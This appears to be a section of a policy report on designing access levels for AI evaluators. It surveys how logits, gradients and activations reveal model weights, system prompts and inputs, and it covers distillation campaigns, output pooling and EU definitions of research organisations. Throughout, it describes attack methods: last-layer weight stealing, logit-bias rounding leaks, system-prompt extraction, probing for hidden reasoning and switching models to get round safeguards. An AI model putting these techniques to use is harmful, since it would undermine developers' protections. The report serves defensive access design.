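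This costs far more than finding h. Finlayson and colleagues estimate that it would take about 1.2 million output vectors and $1,000 for babbage-002, 10.8 million vectors and $150,000 for gpt-3.5-turbo, and over $16 million for a hypothetical 70-billion-parameter model at GPT-4 Turbo's prices. The computing time grows with the sixth power of h, so a model twice as wide takes 64 times as long. From tests on ellipsoids of up to 256 dimensions, they extrapolate to thousands of years for a typical 70-billion-parameter model, though they warn that such figures are rough. They recovered a full ellipsoid from a language model with 1 million parameters and a hidden dimension of 64.

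*The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (Khilar, 2026) explains that an observer cannot recover the rotation, however many logits they collect, because rotating the hidden states and undoing the rotation in W leaves every logit unchanged. When Khilar added random noise to a toy model's logits, the error in the recovered W grew in proportion to the noise, but the method still found the correct hidden dimension, or width, even when the noise was as large as the logits' normal scale. Noise may therefore protect the entries of W without hiding the model's width. *Can Watermarking Techniques Help Prevent LLM Model Stealing?* (2026) proposes hiding the width with targeted changes to the logits, which the developer computes from a private function of the hidden state.

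Adding the same number to every logit leaves the log-probabilities unchanged, so they don't reveal that number. Chen and Gong (2026) found in *Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition* that rounding can reveal it. Computers store numbers with limited precision, and the gaps between the numbers they can store double at each power of two. The logit pairs (30, 28) and (29.875, 27.875) give identical probabilities. But if the software adds a user's bias to them, the sums can fall on different sides of 32, where the rounding changes, and the model may pick a different token.

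Chen and Gong recovered a small Qwen model's original logits for all 128 test inputs on each of three widely used programs for running models, seeing only which tokens the model chose. In a separate experiment, they recovered the complete last layer of a small model, a 512-by-64 matrix, up to an unknown invertible matrix. The method needs logits that stay stable between queries, software that always picks the highest-scoring token, and some knowledge of the logits' range. A developer can block it by subtracting the largest logit before adding the bias. In Chen and Gong's controlled tests, this removed every difference they had observed.

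### Outputs and hidden prompts

A model's scores also depend on all the text before them, including a system prompt that the user can't see. In *Language Model Inversion*, Morris and Zhao (2023) trained a separate model to reconstruct a hidden prompt from next-token probabilities. This separate model recovered 27 per cent of prompts to Llama 2 7B word for word.

*Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues, 2025) used probabilities from many successive tokens, because some parts of a prompt affect the answer only later. The low-rank result made this practical, since slightly more than h log-probabilities contain the same information as all V of them. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, that means about 4,600 numbers per token instead of 100,277.

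Nazir and colleagues recovered 51 per cent of prompts exactly for the chat version of Llama 2, against 23 per cent for the best earlier method. On two datasets their system had not been trained on, they recovered 60 per cent of coding prompts, against 17 per cent for the earlier method, but only 13 per cent of prompts from conversations. With the same settings for both models, exact recovery on the main test was 45 per cent for Llama 2 and 33 per cent for Llama 3. They suspect that Llama 3's more thorough safety and instruction training explains the drop.

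Withholding log-probabilities isn't enough to protect a system prompt, because the model's output text may reveal it. On the base version of Llama 2, which has no chat training, the best of several plain requests for the prompt recovered 62 per cent of the coding prompts exactly, compared with 48 per cent for Nazir and colleagues' own method. *From Models to Services* (2026), a survey of attacks on hosted models, notes that telling a model to keep its prompt secret is also a weak defence.

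A model can obey an instruction to keep something secret and still leak information about it. In *Can You Keep a Secret?*, Holtzman and West (2026) gave five frontier models a secret word, told them not to reveal it, and asked for a story. The word never appeared, but it influenced the topics and imagery. A second model, choosing between two stories, matched the word to the right one up to 79 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. The effect disappeared when the models wrote jokes instead.

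Outputs can reveal other information that a developer may have meant to withhold. The survey describes LLMmap, a tool that needs eight exchanges with an application to identify, with over 95 per cent accuracy, which of 42 model versions it uses, even if the system prompt is unknown. *What do your logits know?* found that researchers could use the top 20 scores to predict, better than chance, attributes of an input that the question was not about. A developer who shares recorded scores with a researcher may therefore disclose more about users' inputs than the questions and answers alone would.

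What a recipient can uncover also depends on what they already have. *An Invariant Latent Space Perspective on Language Model Inversion* (2025) describes how an attacker with full access to a model can recover hidden prompts from text. Anyone can get that access when a developer publishes the weights of a model it also runs as a web service, as Qwen and DeepSeek do. The developer then has to hide the service's system prompt from people who can study the model on their own machines.

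### Gradients, activations and weights

Gradients can reveal a model's parameters with very few queries. *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations* (Milli, Schmidt and colleagues, 2018) studies gradients that show how a model's output responds to a small change in its input. A company might publish these gradients to explain a decision, for instance by highlighting the parts of an image that mattered. For a linear model, f(x) = w · x, the gradient is w, so a single gradient reveals the whole model.

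They also proved a result for networks with one hidden layer of k units:

f(x) = Σ_i w_i max(A_i · x, 0)

Each unit is on for some inputs and off for others. The gradient is the sum of w_i A_i over the units that are on, so it stays constant until a unit switches, then changes by that unit's w_i A_i or its negative. An observer who finds the changes for all k units can build a network that computes the same function. The number of queries grows as k log k, regardless of the input dimension d. Without gradients, it would have to grow at least in proportion to d times k. The proof assumes that the units' weight vectors are linearly independent, and it doesn't cover deeper networks or transformers.

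A rule that grants "gradients" should specify which gradients it means. Evaluators usually want those that show how the model's internal numbers affect its loss, rather than how its input affects its output. These can reveal activations. With the standard loss for next-token prediction, the gradient for row i of W is

(p_i − y_i) g

where p_i is the probability of token i, and y_i is 1 for the correct token and 0 for the others. A recipient who also sees the probabilities can divide by p_i − y_i and read off the hidden state g. A rule that granted last-layer gradients and probabilities but withheld activations would already have given away the final ones.

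Someone who sees both the logits z and the final activations g for h independent inputs can solve z = W g exactly for every entry of W. The unknown G arose only because the observer saw z but not g. The same algebra works for any linear layer whose inputs and outputs a recipient can read, and such layers contain most of a transformer's weights. Recovering a layer with 4,096 inputs takes at least 4,096 independent input-output pairs, and each token the model processes can supply one.

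This follows from the equations rather than from an experiment on a large model, and rounding or rarely used directions would cause errors. It still matters for AL3, which Charnock and colleagues define as giving evaluators full access to activations while the weights stay on the developer's servers. Keeping the weights there doesn't protect them from a recipient who can record every activation at full precision. A developer who wants to protect them also has to limit which activations the recipient can read and at what precision, and control whether recorded values can leave the server.

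Activations can also reveal the input. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that under standard assumptions about a transformer's design, random starting weights and training, two different prompts almost surely produce different hidden states at the last token. Someone could build exceptions by hand, for instance by giving two tokens identical internal representations. The researchers compared about 5 billion pairs drawn from 100,000 prompts, then 343 billion pairs per model in a more demanding test, and found no two prompts with the same hidden state.

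They also recovered prompts in practice. In this kind of model, the hidden state at each position depends only on the text up to that point. If the earlier tokens are known, only one next token fits the observed state. The method recovered 100 prompts of 20 tokens from GPT-2 Small without error, taking 28 seconds each on average. It also recovered 50 shorter prompts without error from each of two larger models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, whose weights were stored at very low precision. The method requires the hidden states at every position in one layer and a copy of the model to compare them with. Nikolaou and colleagues leave open how to recover prompts efficiently from the last hidden state alone.

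The invertibility result applies only to text. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) notes that typical language models are not invertible for arbitrary numerical inputs. Access rules usually concern text, so the narrower result is enough. If a developer removes customers' conversations from a dataset but keeps the activations those conversations produced, anyone with the model's weights may be able to recover the conversations. Nikolaou and colleagues argue that stored hidden states should have the same legal protection as the prompts themselves.

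The result also helps explain why prompt inversion works. Log-probabilities for the whole vocabulary determine the final hidden state up to an unknown invertible matrix, and almost surely only one prompt produces that hidden state. At full precision, the log-probabilities therefore contain enough information to identify the prompt, even when Nazir and colleagues' system fails to recover it. A better method could raise the recovery rate without any change to the interface.

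### Weights and training data

Developers often publish a model's weights but not its training data. *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights* (Morris, Yin and colleagues, 2025) studies how much the weights reveal about the fine-tuning data. It assumes an outsider has the weights from before and after fine-tuning and knows some details of the training. Training shifts the weights in a direction that depends on the data, so the method searches a large public collection of text for examples that would together push the original weights towards the final ones.

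They tested the selected examples by training a new model on them. This model sorted news articles into four topics with 80 per cent accuracy, compared with about 65 per cent for a model trained on randomly selected examples and 88 per cent for one trained on the real data. The method helped less on film reviews, where accuracy was 64 per cent, compared with 55 per cent for random selection and 81 per cent for the real data. For a Llama model fine-tuned on web pages, they measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. Perplexity was 3.3 with random examples, 2.3 with the selected examples and 2.0 with the real data.

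The method finds a useful substitute for the training data, not the data itself, and it works even when the public collection contains none of the original documents. In the web-page test, a measure of the distance between the selected texts and the real ones fell only from 1.331 to 1.329, although the selected texts were much more useful for training. Withholding a fine-tuning dataset may still protect the privacy of people in it against this method, but it may not stop others from reproducing the dataset's effect. Morris and colleagues mention other research that extracted individual training examples by having a model generate them, so withholding the dataset doesn't guarantee privacy.

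### The inferences side by side

In the table, "exact" means an observer recovers the withheld component itself or a perfect equivalent. "Partial" means recovery with a known gap, and "statistical" means a guess that is better than chance but may be wrong.

| Given component | Inferred component | Recovery | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logits or log-probabilities for the whole vocabulary | Hidden dimension | Exact | Carlini and colleagues, five OpenAI models |
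| Logits or log-probabilities for the whole vocabulary | Last-layer weights W | Partial, up to an unknown invertible matrix | Carlini and colleagues, two OpenAI models |
| Token choices, with control of logit bias | Original logits | Exact under stated assumptions | Chen and Gong, small open models |
| Output probabilities | Hidden prompt | Statistical, 13 to 60 per cent word for word | Nazir and colleagues, Llama 2 Chat |
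| Text of a story | Secret word in the prompt | Statistical, up to 79 per cent where chance is 50 | Holtzman and West, five frontier models |
| Text replies | Model version | Statistical, over 95 per cent among 42 versions | LLMmap, described in *From Models to Services* |
| Input gradients and outputs | Parameters of a network with one hidden layer | Exact in function | Milli and colleagues, proof |
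| Last-layer gradients and probabilities | Final hidden state | Exact | Algebra |
| Inputs and outputs of a linear layer | Weights of that layer | Exact, apart from rounding and unused directions | Algebra |
| Hidden states at every position, plus the model | Input text | Exact | Nikolaou and colleagues, open models of up to 8 billion parameters |
| Weights before and after fine-tuning | Fine-tuning data | Statistical, finds data with a similar effect | Morris and colleagues, small open models |

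Anyone who has a model's weights and the code to run them can compute its logits, activations and gradients for any input. An access rule therefore can't grant the weights while withholding these, though it can still withhold the system prompt, the classifiers and the training data. Working out the weights from the logits, activations and gradients is much harder.

Several rows depend on a combination of permissions, so a drafter should have a specialist test all the permissions in an access level together, at the precision and volume the level allows. A result for five log-probabilities per token may not hold for log-probabilities of the whole vocabulary. Volume matters because fewer than h output vectors can't reveal h. But a limit set just below h would itself reveal h, and Carlini and colleagues point out that any such threshold must be independent of the actual value.

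If the test shows a leak, the developer can tighten the permission, or accept the leak and list the inferred component as granted. Listing it is more honest when the information is harmless or useful, as a model's width may be for an auditor. The developer should record the test's date and the exact interface tested, since a new feature or a better method can change the result.

### What nobody has shown

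Nobody has shown that ordinary queries can recover the full weights of a frontier model. Carlini and colleagues recovered one layer and saw no obvious way to go further, because the layers below it are non-linear.

Researchers have recovered only much smaller networks in full. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Isolated Bias-Free GLU Feed-Forward Blocks by Antipodal Separation* (2026) cites the extraction of a network with 1.2 million parameters, about 58,000 times smaller than a 70-billion-parameter model. Like most targets of this research, that network used simple units that are either off or linear, as in Milli and colleagues' proof. According to *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (November 2026), the efficient attacks typically need 64-bit arithmetic and small or simple networks. They could not extract that paper's own target, which used 16-bit arithmetic. Commercial language models also take tokens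 rather than freely adjustable numbers as input, and contain attention and other parts that these attacks can't handle.

Research is moving towards the components that transformers use. *Curvature Cryptanalysis of Smooth Transformer Feed-Forward Networks* (2026) studies feed-forward networks with smooth units, while the paper on GLU blocks studies those blocks in isolation. A drafter should check what an attack needed before deciding that it threatens an ordinary API. In *Extraction meets Distillation* (2026), for example, several stages of the extraction use gradients, hidden activations and some of the true weights, none of which an ordinary customer can see.

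Khilar gives a reason to think that some weights can't be recovered from outputs. In a toy model with 64-dimensional hidden states, the inputs varied in only 8 dimensions. Weights that act on the other 56 had no effect on any output, so Khilar could change 1,792 of the 2,048 entries in one matrix, or 87.5 per cent, without changing any logit by more than rounding error. It is an open question whether inputs to a real language model leave as large a share of the dimensions unused.

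Hiding a model's weights doesn't keep its abilities secret, however. *Extraction meets Distillation* notes that two models can agree on a test set and have quite different weights. Someone who trains a copy on a model's outputs therefore doesn't need to recover the original's weights.

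## Keeping access levels separate when outputs can be copied or pooled

### Copying what a model does

Distillation trains one model, called the student, on the outputs of another, called the teacher. The student has its own weights and may be much smaller. Withholding the teacher's weights therefore protects the weights themselves better than it protects the teacher's capabilities. Hurel and colleagues list "Model Theft" and "Capability Reconstruction" as separate risks. Access rules should also treat them separately, because a limit that prevents one may not prevent the other.

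Distillation traditionally trains a student model to match a teacher model's next-token probabilities. *Teaching Agents in their Own Style* (2026) notes that black-box agents don't reveal those probabilities, so people have to distil from text alone. Hiding probabilities makes it harder to recover the weights of the last layer, but doesn't stop someone collecting a model's worked solutions and training on them.

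A model distilled from another model's outputs is an incomplete copy. *Bounded Behavioral Indistinguishability for Black-Box LLM Distillation* (2026) found that distillation made a student harder to tell from its teacher but left detectable differences. *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses* (2026) argues that even a student that matches its teacher's score on a main test may lack abilities the test doesn't measure. Safety training is often lost, according to research cited in *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026). The student also lacks the teacher's classifiers and monitoring, which stay on the developer's servers. It may therefore be less capable than the teacher but more willing to help with something dangerous.

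### The accusations of 2025 and 2026

Most of the public evidence of large-scale distillation comes from the companies that say rivals copied them. OpenAI said in January 2025 that the Chinese company DeepSeek may have used OpenAI's data to train a competing model, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic, fighting lawsuits over alleged copying of song lyrics, accuses Alibaba*. In a February 2026 letter to a US House committee, quoted in Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*, OpenAI said that DeepSeek was still trying to "free-ride" on American laboratories and that Chinese firms used third-party routing services to get around OpenAI's access restrictions.

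Anthropic has published figures for individual laboratories. The first three rows below come from its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), and the rest come from its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026).

| Laboratory | Period | Exchanges with Claude | Fraudulent accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Before late February 2026 | Over 150,000 | About 24,000 for DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax together |
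| Moonshot | Before late February 2026 | Over 3.4 million | Hundreds |
| MiniMax | Before late February 2026 | Over 13 million | No separate figure |
| Alibaba | May to July 2026 | Over 151 million | More than 3,500 at the daily peak |
| Moonshot | May to July 2026 | Over 23 million | 5,380 in one ten-day case |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July 2026 | Over 12.1 million | No figure |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July 2026 | Over 3.4 million | 273 in one ten-day campaign |
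| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April 2026 | Over 400,000 | More than 1,500 |

In a letter of 10 June, Anthropic had already accused Alibaba of conducting 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June. That period overlaps with the one in the table, so the two counts can't be added together.

Anthropic alleges that Alibaba collected Claude's reasoning to train three versions of its Qwen models. Moonshot and DeepSeek allegedly passed some of their customers' requests to Claude without telling the customers, and kept answers for training. Xiaomi allegedly replayed its users' conversations through Claude, and SenseTime's training data included transcripts bought from data vendors.

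*Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) reports that Alibaba did not respond to requests for comment in June. *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (Internazionale, 2026) reports that it did not respond in September either. Chen and Zhang write for the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times. They quote Tian Feng, a former head of SenseTime's research institute, who calls distillation a widely used technique and the accusations an attempt to hold back China's progress.

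The US government backed the companies in September with a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (NSA, CISA and FBI, 2026). It names six China-based companies and calls distillation the core of their development strategy. According to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), China's commerce ministry replied that the allegations were groundless, that developers everywhere, including American ones, use distillation, and that China would retaliate against any measures.

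The evidence is stronger for the traffic than for its effects. Anthropic can count requests on its own servers, though outsiders can't check how it linked accounts to laboratories. The counts don't show how much a student model improved. For example, Zhipu made over 3 million exchanges in ten days, but most were to clean up text it had already collected.

Some of the advisory's details may also be wrong. It dates DeepSeek's copying to between late 2024 and mid-2025, but its list of copied models includes Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in late September 2025. According to the advisory, Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on data from Claude Fable 5, but the blogger natolambert, in *How distillation is used today*, thinks Fable 5 came out too late to have affected Kimi K3. The post also describes training on a teacher model's answers as only the start of a long process.

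### How much ability the student gains

Nobody has published a measurement of how much Qwen or Kimi gained from Claude. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026, but that figure doesn't separate the effect of distillation from that of the laboratories' own research. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* calls the benefits "very jagged", with massive gains for some capabilities, particularly where a laboratory has no full training pipeline. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* argues that training on a rival's outputs mainly helps a laboratory catch up with the rival rather than overtake it.

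In small experiments reported in *Communicative On-Policy Distillation* (2026), a student model that could consult a stronger black-box model during training later scored 59.8 without its help, while a student that learned only from its own successes scored 52.1. On other software tasks, a trained student with 9 billion parameters scored 30.3, against 30.6 for a larger model of the same generation. The larger model wasn't the teacher, so this result shows a useful gain but not what share of the teacher's ability the student acquired.

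Developers often show only a summary of a model's chain of thought to make distillation harder. Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2026), in *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces*, tested how much this helps. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on material from OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini, which hides its reasoning, and measured Llama's score on competition mathematics problems. In one version, a separate model filled in plausible reasoning for each answer.

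| What Llama 3.1 8B trained on | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Nothing further | 42.1% |
| GPT-5.4 mini's answers | 13.0% |
| Its answers and reasoning summaries | 16.4% |
| Its answers with reconstructed reasoning | 52.4% |
| Full reasoning from the open model DeepSeek R1 | 59.6% |

Hiding the reasoning defeated the simplest kind of copying, because training the student model on the answers alone made it much worse. Training it on reconstructed reasoning made it better than it was originally. But the model that reconstructed the reasoning had learned from R1, so some of the gain may have come from R1. Training directly on R1's reasoning worked better still, so someone with R1 had no need to copy GPT-5.4 mini in this case.

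GPT-5.4 mini's answers made a clearer difference when the reconstruction relied on a weaker open model. A Qwen student trained this way scored 31.6 per cent on a harder science and mathematics exam, up from 28.3 per cent before training. Training on the weaker model's own reasoning lowered the score to 19.7 per cent.

The number of queries also affected the student's score. After 5,000 queries to GPT-5.4 mini, the Qwen student scored 67.0 per cent on the competition problems, below its original 71.2 per cent, but after 15,000 it scored 80.8 per cent. Zhang and colleagues put the cost of 10,000 queries at about $173, so 15,000 would cost around $260.

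*Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) also found that a student model learns little from answers alone. A small Qwen student solved 74.9 per cent of school mathematics problems after training on full reasoning, 13.6 per cent after training on reasoning rewritten to be hard to learn from, and 6.1 per cent after training on answers only. Hiding a model's reasoning therefore makes the model harder to copy, but an access rule can't assume that the reasoning will stay hidden. According to Anthropic, one laboratory sent over 12,000 test requests to find ways of extracting Claude's hidden reasoning. Most failed, but some worked, and the laboratory used them in a larger campaign.

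Restricting topics doesn't fully solve the problem either. Anthropic reports, without giving figures, that a student model can gain dangerous biological or cyber abilities even when the exchanges it is trained on contain little about those subjects, because general reasoning carries over. If this is right, an access level that blocks questions about pathogens can still let users copy some of the ability the block was meant to contain.

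### Pooling

Recipients pool access when they combine permissions or outputs that would be harmless separately. Suppose one laboratory is allowed to record a model's logits and another its final activations, both on the same public test questions. Neither laboratory has the weights of the last layer, but with enough questions the two can calculate those weights together. A single recipient can also pool access over time. A university that received a model's original weights last year and its fine-tuned weights this year can compare the two and find data that has a similar effect to the fine-tuning data, even if neither agreement mentioned training data.

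Users' outputs can be pooled without the users coordinating. *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) describes intermediaries who split one subscription's quota among several users and sell logs of requests and answers to model makers. A student who uses such a service to write code may be adding to a distillation dataset without knowing it. Outputs from different companies' models can also be combined. Anthropic says Zhipu distilled another American laboratory's model on hacking challenges and used Claude mainly to grade the results. Neither provider's own limits would have covered the combination, which is why the NSA, CISA and FBI recommend comparing activity across providers.

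The Moonshot case shows why it matters whether a limit applies to each account or to the whole organisation. Moonshot allegedly sent almost 300,000 requests in ten days through 5,380 accounts, or about 30,000 a day. If the requests were spread evenly, each account sent fewer than six a day and would never have reached a daily limit of 100. Under that limit, the same accounts could have sent 538,000 requests a day. With a limit of 10,000 a day for the whole organisation, the same traffic would have taken about 30 days.

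Alibaba's accounts were busier. On the peak day, more than 3,500 of them made nearly 3 million exchanges, or about 860 each. The daily limit of 100 per account would have stopped most of those exchanges. But 30,000 accounts could have made 3 million exchanges within the limit, and Anthropic describes one network that ran more than 20,000 accounts at once.

An honest evaluator is more likely to hit the account limit, which lets Moonshot's traffic through. A test with 200 tasks, ten attempts at each and 50 requests per attempt needs 100,000 requests. At the account limit of 100 a day, that would take 1,000 days from one account, compared with ten days under the organisation limit.

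A limit per organisation works only if the developer can tell which accounts belong to the same organisation. Anthropic says it tries to trace suspicious accounts to an organisation instead of banning them one by one. The limit also has to allow for size, since a university where 400 students each send 30 requests a day would exceed 10,000 a day. The developer also needs to define whether a subsidiary or reseller counts as part of the same organisation.

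### Defining a level by what it reveals

The definition of an access level should list both what the level shows a recipient and what the recipient can infer from it. The entry below adds this to the template for access levels. All its terms are invented.

| Field | Entry for a research query level |
|---|---|
| Displayed | Text answers, reasoning summaries, and the probabilities of the five most likely tokens to two decimal places |
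| Inferable | Model version, parts of the system prompt, and enough training material for a small student model |
| Volume | 50,000 requests a month and 300,000 in total, across all of the organisation's accounts |
| Threats the boundary should stop | Recovery of last-layer weights, and distillation on the scale of millions of exchanges |
| Threats it does not stop | Small-scale distillation, and a single harmful answer |
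| Retest | Before a new feature, output or model version becomes available at this level |

Precision and volume should be stated as numbers because the inferences depend on them. The 300,000 total matters as much as the monthly limit, because without it a recipient could stay within the monthly limit and still collect 1.2 million answers in two years. Even 300,000 is 20 times the number of queries that raised the Qwen student's score by almost ten points, so the entry lists small-scale distillation as something the level doesn't stop. No published experiment gives a safe number for a frontier model.

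The right limits depend on the threat. Rounding probabilities helps hide a model's last layer but doesn't stop distillation from text. A request limit slows distillation, but it doesn't stop a person who needs only one dangerous answer. Unless the developer states what a limit is for, nobody can judge whether it works or whether an evaluator should be exempt.

The developer has to retest before a change goes live. According to Anthropic, when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. The developer should also test combinations of levels. Six levels make 15 pairs, and the most urgent to test are those that cover the same model version. Before granting a recipient anything new, the developer should check it against everything that recipient has already received, including data the recipient was allowed to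 keep.

A strict access level can also fail because a similar model is available on easier terms. Anthropic reports that Zhipu first targeted the cyber abilities of Claude Fable, but its safeguards led Zhipu to switch to Claude Opus 4.6 and another company's model. The test for a restricted model should therefore include what the same recipient can get from the developer's other models.

### What the defences cost evaluators

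Suppose a model gives a dangerous one-word answer 1 per cent of the time. An evaluator estimating this rate by sampling needs 0.01 × 0.99 / 0.001² = 9,900 samples for a standard error of 0.1 percentage points. If the answer is a single token and the interface returns its exact probability, one query is enough. Rounding probabilities to two decimal places would show a rate of 0.4 per cent as zero, and an interface that returns only the five most likely tokens would omit an answer ranked sixth. Developers can reasonably apply these limits to the public interface, but imposing them on an evaluator to prevent distillation makes little sense, since the evaluator could distil from the model's text anyway.

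Rate limits are more relevant to distillation, but Charnock and colleagues warn that they can prevent evaluators from getting statistically significant results. A fixed total number of requests agreed for each evaluation would hinder the evaluator less than a low daily limit, because the evaluator could use the requests quickly and repeat a failed test. The developer can count requests without reading them, which keeps the evaluator's tests confidential.

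Checks on who is behind an account also affect honest users. Anthropic tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups because fraudulent users often exploited these routes. A small research group would use the same routes to get access.

Altering outputs is riskier for research than limiting them. The NSA, CISA and FBI advise companies to alter responses subtly when they suspect distillation. If a company wrongly suspected an evaluator, the evaluator would unknowingly test a deliberately worsened model and might report that the model lacked a dangerous skill. Evaluation contracts should therefore guarantee unaltered outputs.

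Altered reasoning can also be less useful to ordinary users. *Hiding in Plain Sight* says earlier methods either left detectable traces or could make the reasoning unhelpful to read. *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation* (2025) tries to change the wording while keeping the content. This lowered a large student model's score on a mathematics competition from 54.17 to 46.88, so the model could still learn a lot from the reworded reasoning.

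On-site work prevents a recipient from taking files away and combining them with someone else's. Charnock and colleagues list measures from other industries, such as document rooms, escorts, accounts that expire automatically, and permissions limited to the job. These take up the developer's staff time, and travel is hard for small or distant groups. These measures also can't stop people from remembering what they saw. Charnock and colleagues note that evaluators who work for several companies could pass on knowledge unintentionally.

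A secure enclave is a protected computing environment that can run an evaluator's test on a developer's model without giving either side full access to the other's material. An evaluator could analyse activations inside it and take away only the agreed result. Charnock and colleagues say that enclaves still require all parties to be online at once, and that such tools probably need to become more efficient before they can reliably handle large computations. The enclave also needs a limit on results, because a program could otherwise export the activations a few numbers at a time. The developer and the evaluator should agree beforehand on the size and format of the results, and on how the evaluator can request more if a test finds something unexpected.

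## Defining research organisations and independent evaluators

Developers have to decide who counts as a researcher or an evaluator before they can exempt these groups from query limits or give them gradients and unfiltered models. European law has detailed definitions that developers could borrow, although legislators wrote them for copyright and for data held by online platforms.

### Five tests for a researcher

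A drafter can test an applicant's institution, project, independence, competence or security. Each test lets in some people the others would stop.

| Test | Typical evidence | Who may pass despite being unsuitable | Who may fail despite being suitable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Institutional status | Contract with a university or institute | A careless employee of a respected institution | A skilled researcher without a post |
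| Purpose of the project | Research plan | A rival's engineer with a plausible plan | Someone exploring a model without a fixed question |
| Independence | List of funders and interests | Someone with no ties and no expertise | A specialist who once worked for a developer |
| Competence | Publications, past evaluations, a practical exercise | A skilled employee of a rival | A newcomer, or an expert from another field |
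| Security | Description or audit of systems | A wealthy company with a commercial motive | A small group that can't afford secure systems |

Institutional status is the easiest criterion to check, but it reveals little about the project. The EU AI Act uses a purpose test, which assesses the project itself. *What Is a ‘Research Organisation’ and Why It Matters* (Quintais, 2025) explains that the Act doesn't apply to models developed and put into service solely for scientific research, but can apply once a model goes on the market. An access rule similarly needs to cover later changes in use, because a recipient can use the same outputs first for a paper and then for a product.

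A rule requiring evaluators to be independent needs to specify whom they must be independent of. An applicant may have no ties to the developer whose model they want to test but be paid by that developer's main competitor. The competence and security required of applicants depend on the access level. Someone skilled at testing a chatbot through conversation may not know how to analyse activations, and a researcher who works only on the developer's hardware needs fewer security systems of their own.

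Requiring all five tests also excludes more suitable applicants. If each test wrongly rejects 10 per cent of them, and the errors are independent, only about 59 per cent (0.9^5) pass all five. A drafter should therefore require each test only for the access levels that need it.

### The EU definition, clause by clause

*Directive (EU) 2019/790* (European Parliament and Council, 2019), the EU's copyright directive, defines "research organisation" in Article 2(1). It lets such organisations copy lawfully accessible works for computer analysis, even if the copyright holder objects. An applicant must satisfy all four parts of the definition.

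The applicant must be a university, a research institute or "any other entity". Recital 12, part of the directive's explanatory introduction, gives hospitals that carry out research as an example. An organisation therefore needs no academic accreditation, and a non-profit company can qualify. An individual working alone does not qualify, because they are not an organisation.

The entity's primary goal must be scientific research, or education that also involves scientific research. This test applies to the whole entity, so a company that mainly sells software doesn't qualify just because one of its departments publishes papers. The EU's Court of Justice has interpreted a similar definition in the state aid rules and, according to Lexxion's *Research Organisations, their Primary Objectives and their Shareholders*, treated the primary goal as the key criterion. Those rules also require a research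 body with commercial activities to account for them separately. Article 2(1) has no such requirement, but a developer could add one for a non-profit that both studies models and sells consultancy.

It is less clear whether testing a model for a client counts as scientific research. An evaluator that designs new methods and publishes them has a good case for being treated as a research organisation, and a better one than an evaluator that runs a standard test and sends the client a certificate, although the latter's work may matter just as much for safety. A rule meant to cover both kinds of evaluator should define evaluators separately from research organisations.

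The entity must also meet one of two conditions. The first is that it operates on a not-for-profit basis or reinvests all profits in its scientific research. The second is that it pursues a public-interest mission recognised by an EU member state. Public funding, a national law or a public contract can be evidence of such a mission. A body that makes a profit may therefore still qualify through its public mission. A developer outside Europe that copies the definition would need to replace "Member State" with the governments whose recognition it accepts.

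Under the last part of the definition, a company that exercises "decisive influence" over the organisation must not get privileged access to its research results. If an AI company creates a non-profit institute, appoints most of its board and receives every paper a month before anyone else, the institute does not qualify, even though it makes no profit and does only research.

The bar has gaps. If the company only gives the institute a grant and gets the papers a month early in return, it has preferential access but perhaps no decisive influence, so the institute may still qualify. If the company instead controls the board but receives the papers at the same time as everyone else, the institute seems to satisfy the wording of Article 2(1). But recital 12 excludes organisations whose controlling company *could* get preferential access, which suggests that control alone may be enough to disqualify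 them.

The bar leaves a bigger gap for AI models because it covers research results but not the material behind them. A controlling company could wait for the published paper like everyone else and still obtain the millions of model outputs that the researchers collected. An access rule that borrows this clause should cover recorded outputs, activations and notes as well as results. It should also apply to any funder that receives them, even one that doesn't control the organisation.

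Courts may also interpret the definition broadly. In a case Quintais describes, the photographer Robert Kneschke sued LAION, a German non-profit that had included his photograph in an AI training dataset. The Hamburg Regional Court, ruling at first instance, treated LAION as a research organisation under the German version of the rule. It didn't matter to the court that companies used the dataset for commercial models, or that some LAION members did paid work for such companies. Quintais warns that countries may implement the definition differently, and suggests that the Court of Justice may have to settle its meaning.

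Reading the definition of a research organisation broadly does little harm in copyright. Recital 17 says that any harm to copyright holders would be minimal, because the exception covers only bodies doing scientific research. If a developer used the same definition to decide who may copy a model's weights, one mistaken approval could be irreversible. The definition can be a reasonable entry condition for a research access level, but it contains no test of security or competence.

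### How "vetted researcher" builds on it

Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act adds some of the missing tests. It gives vetted researchers access to non-public data from very large online platforms and search engines, defined as those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The researchers must study systemic risks in the EU, such as threats to elections, or the measures platforms take against those risks.

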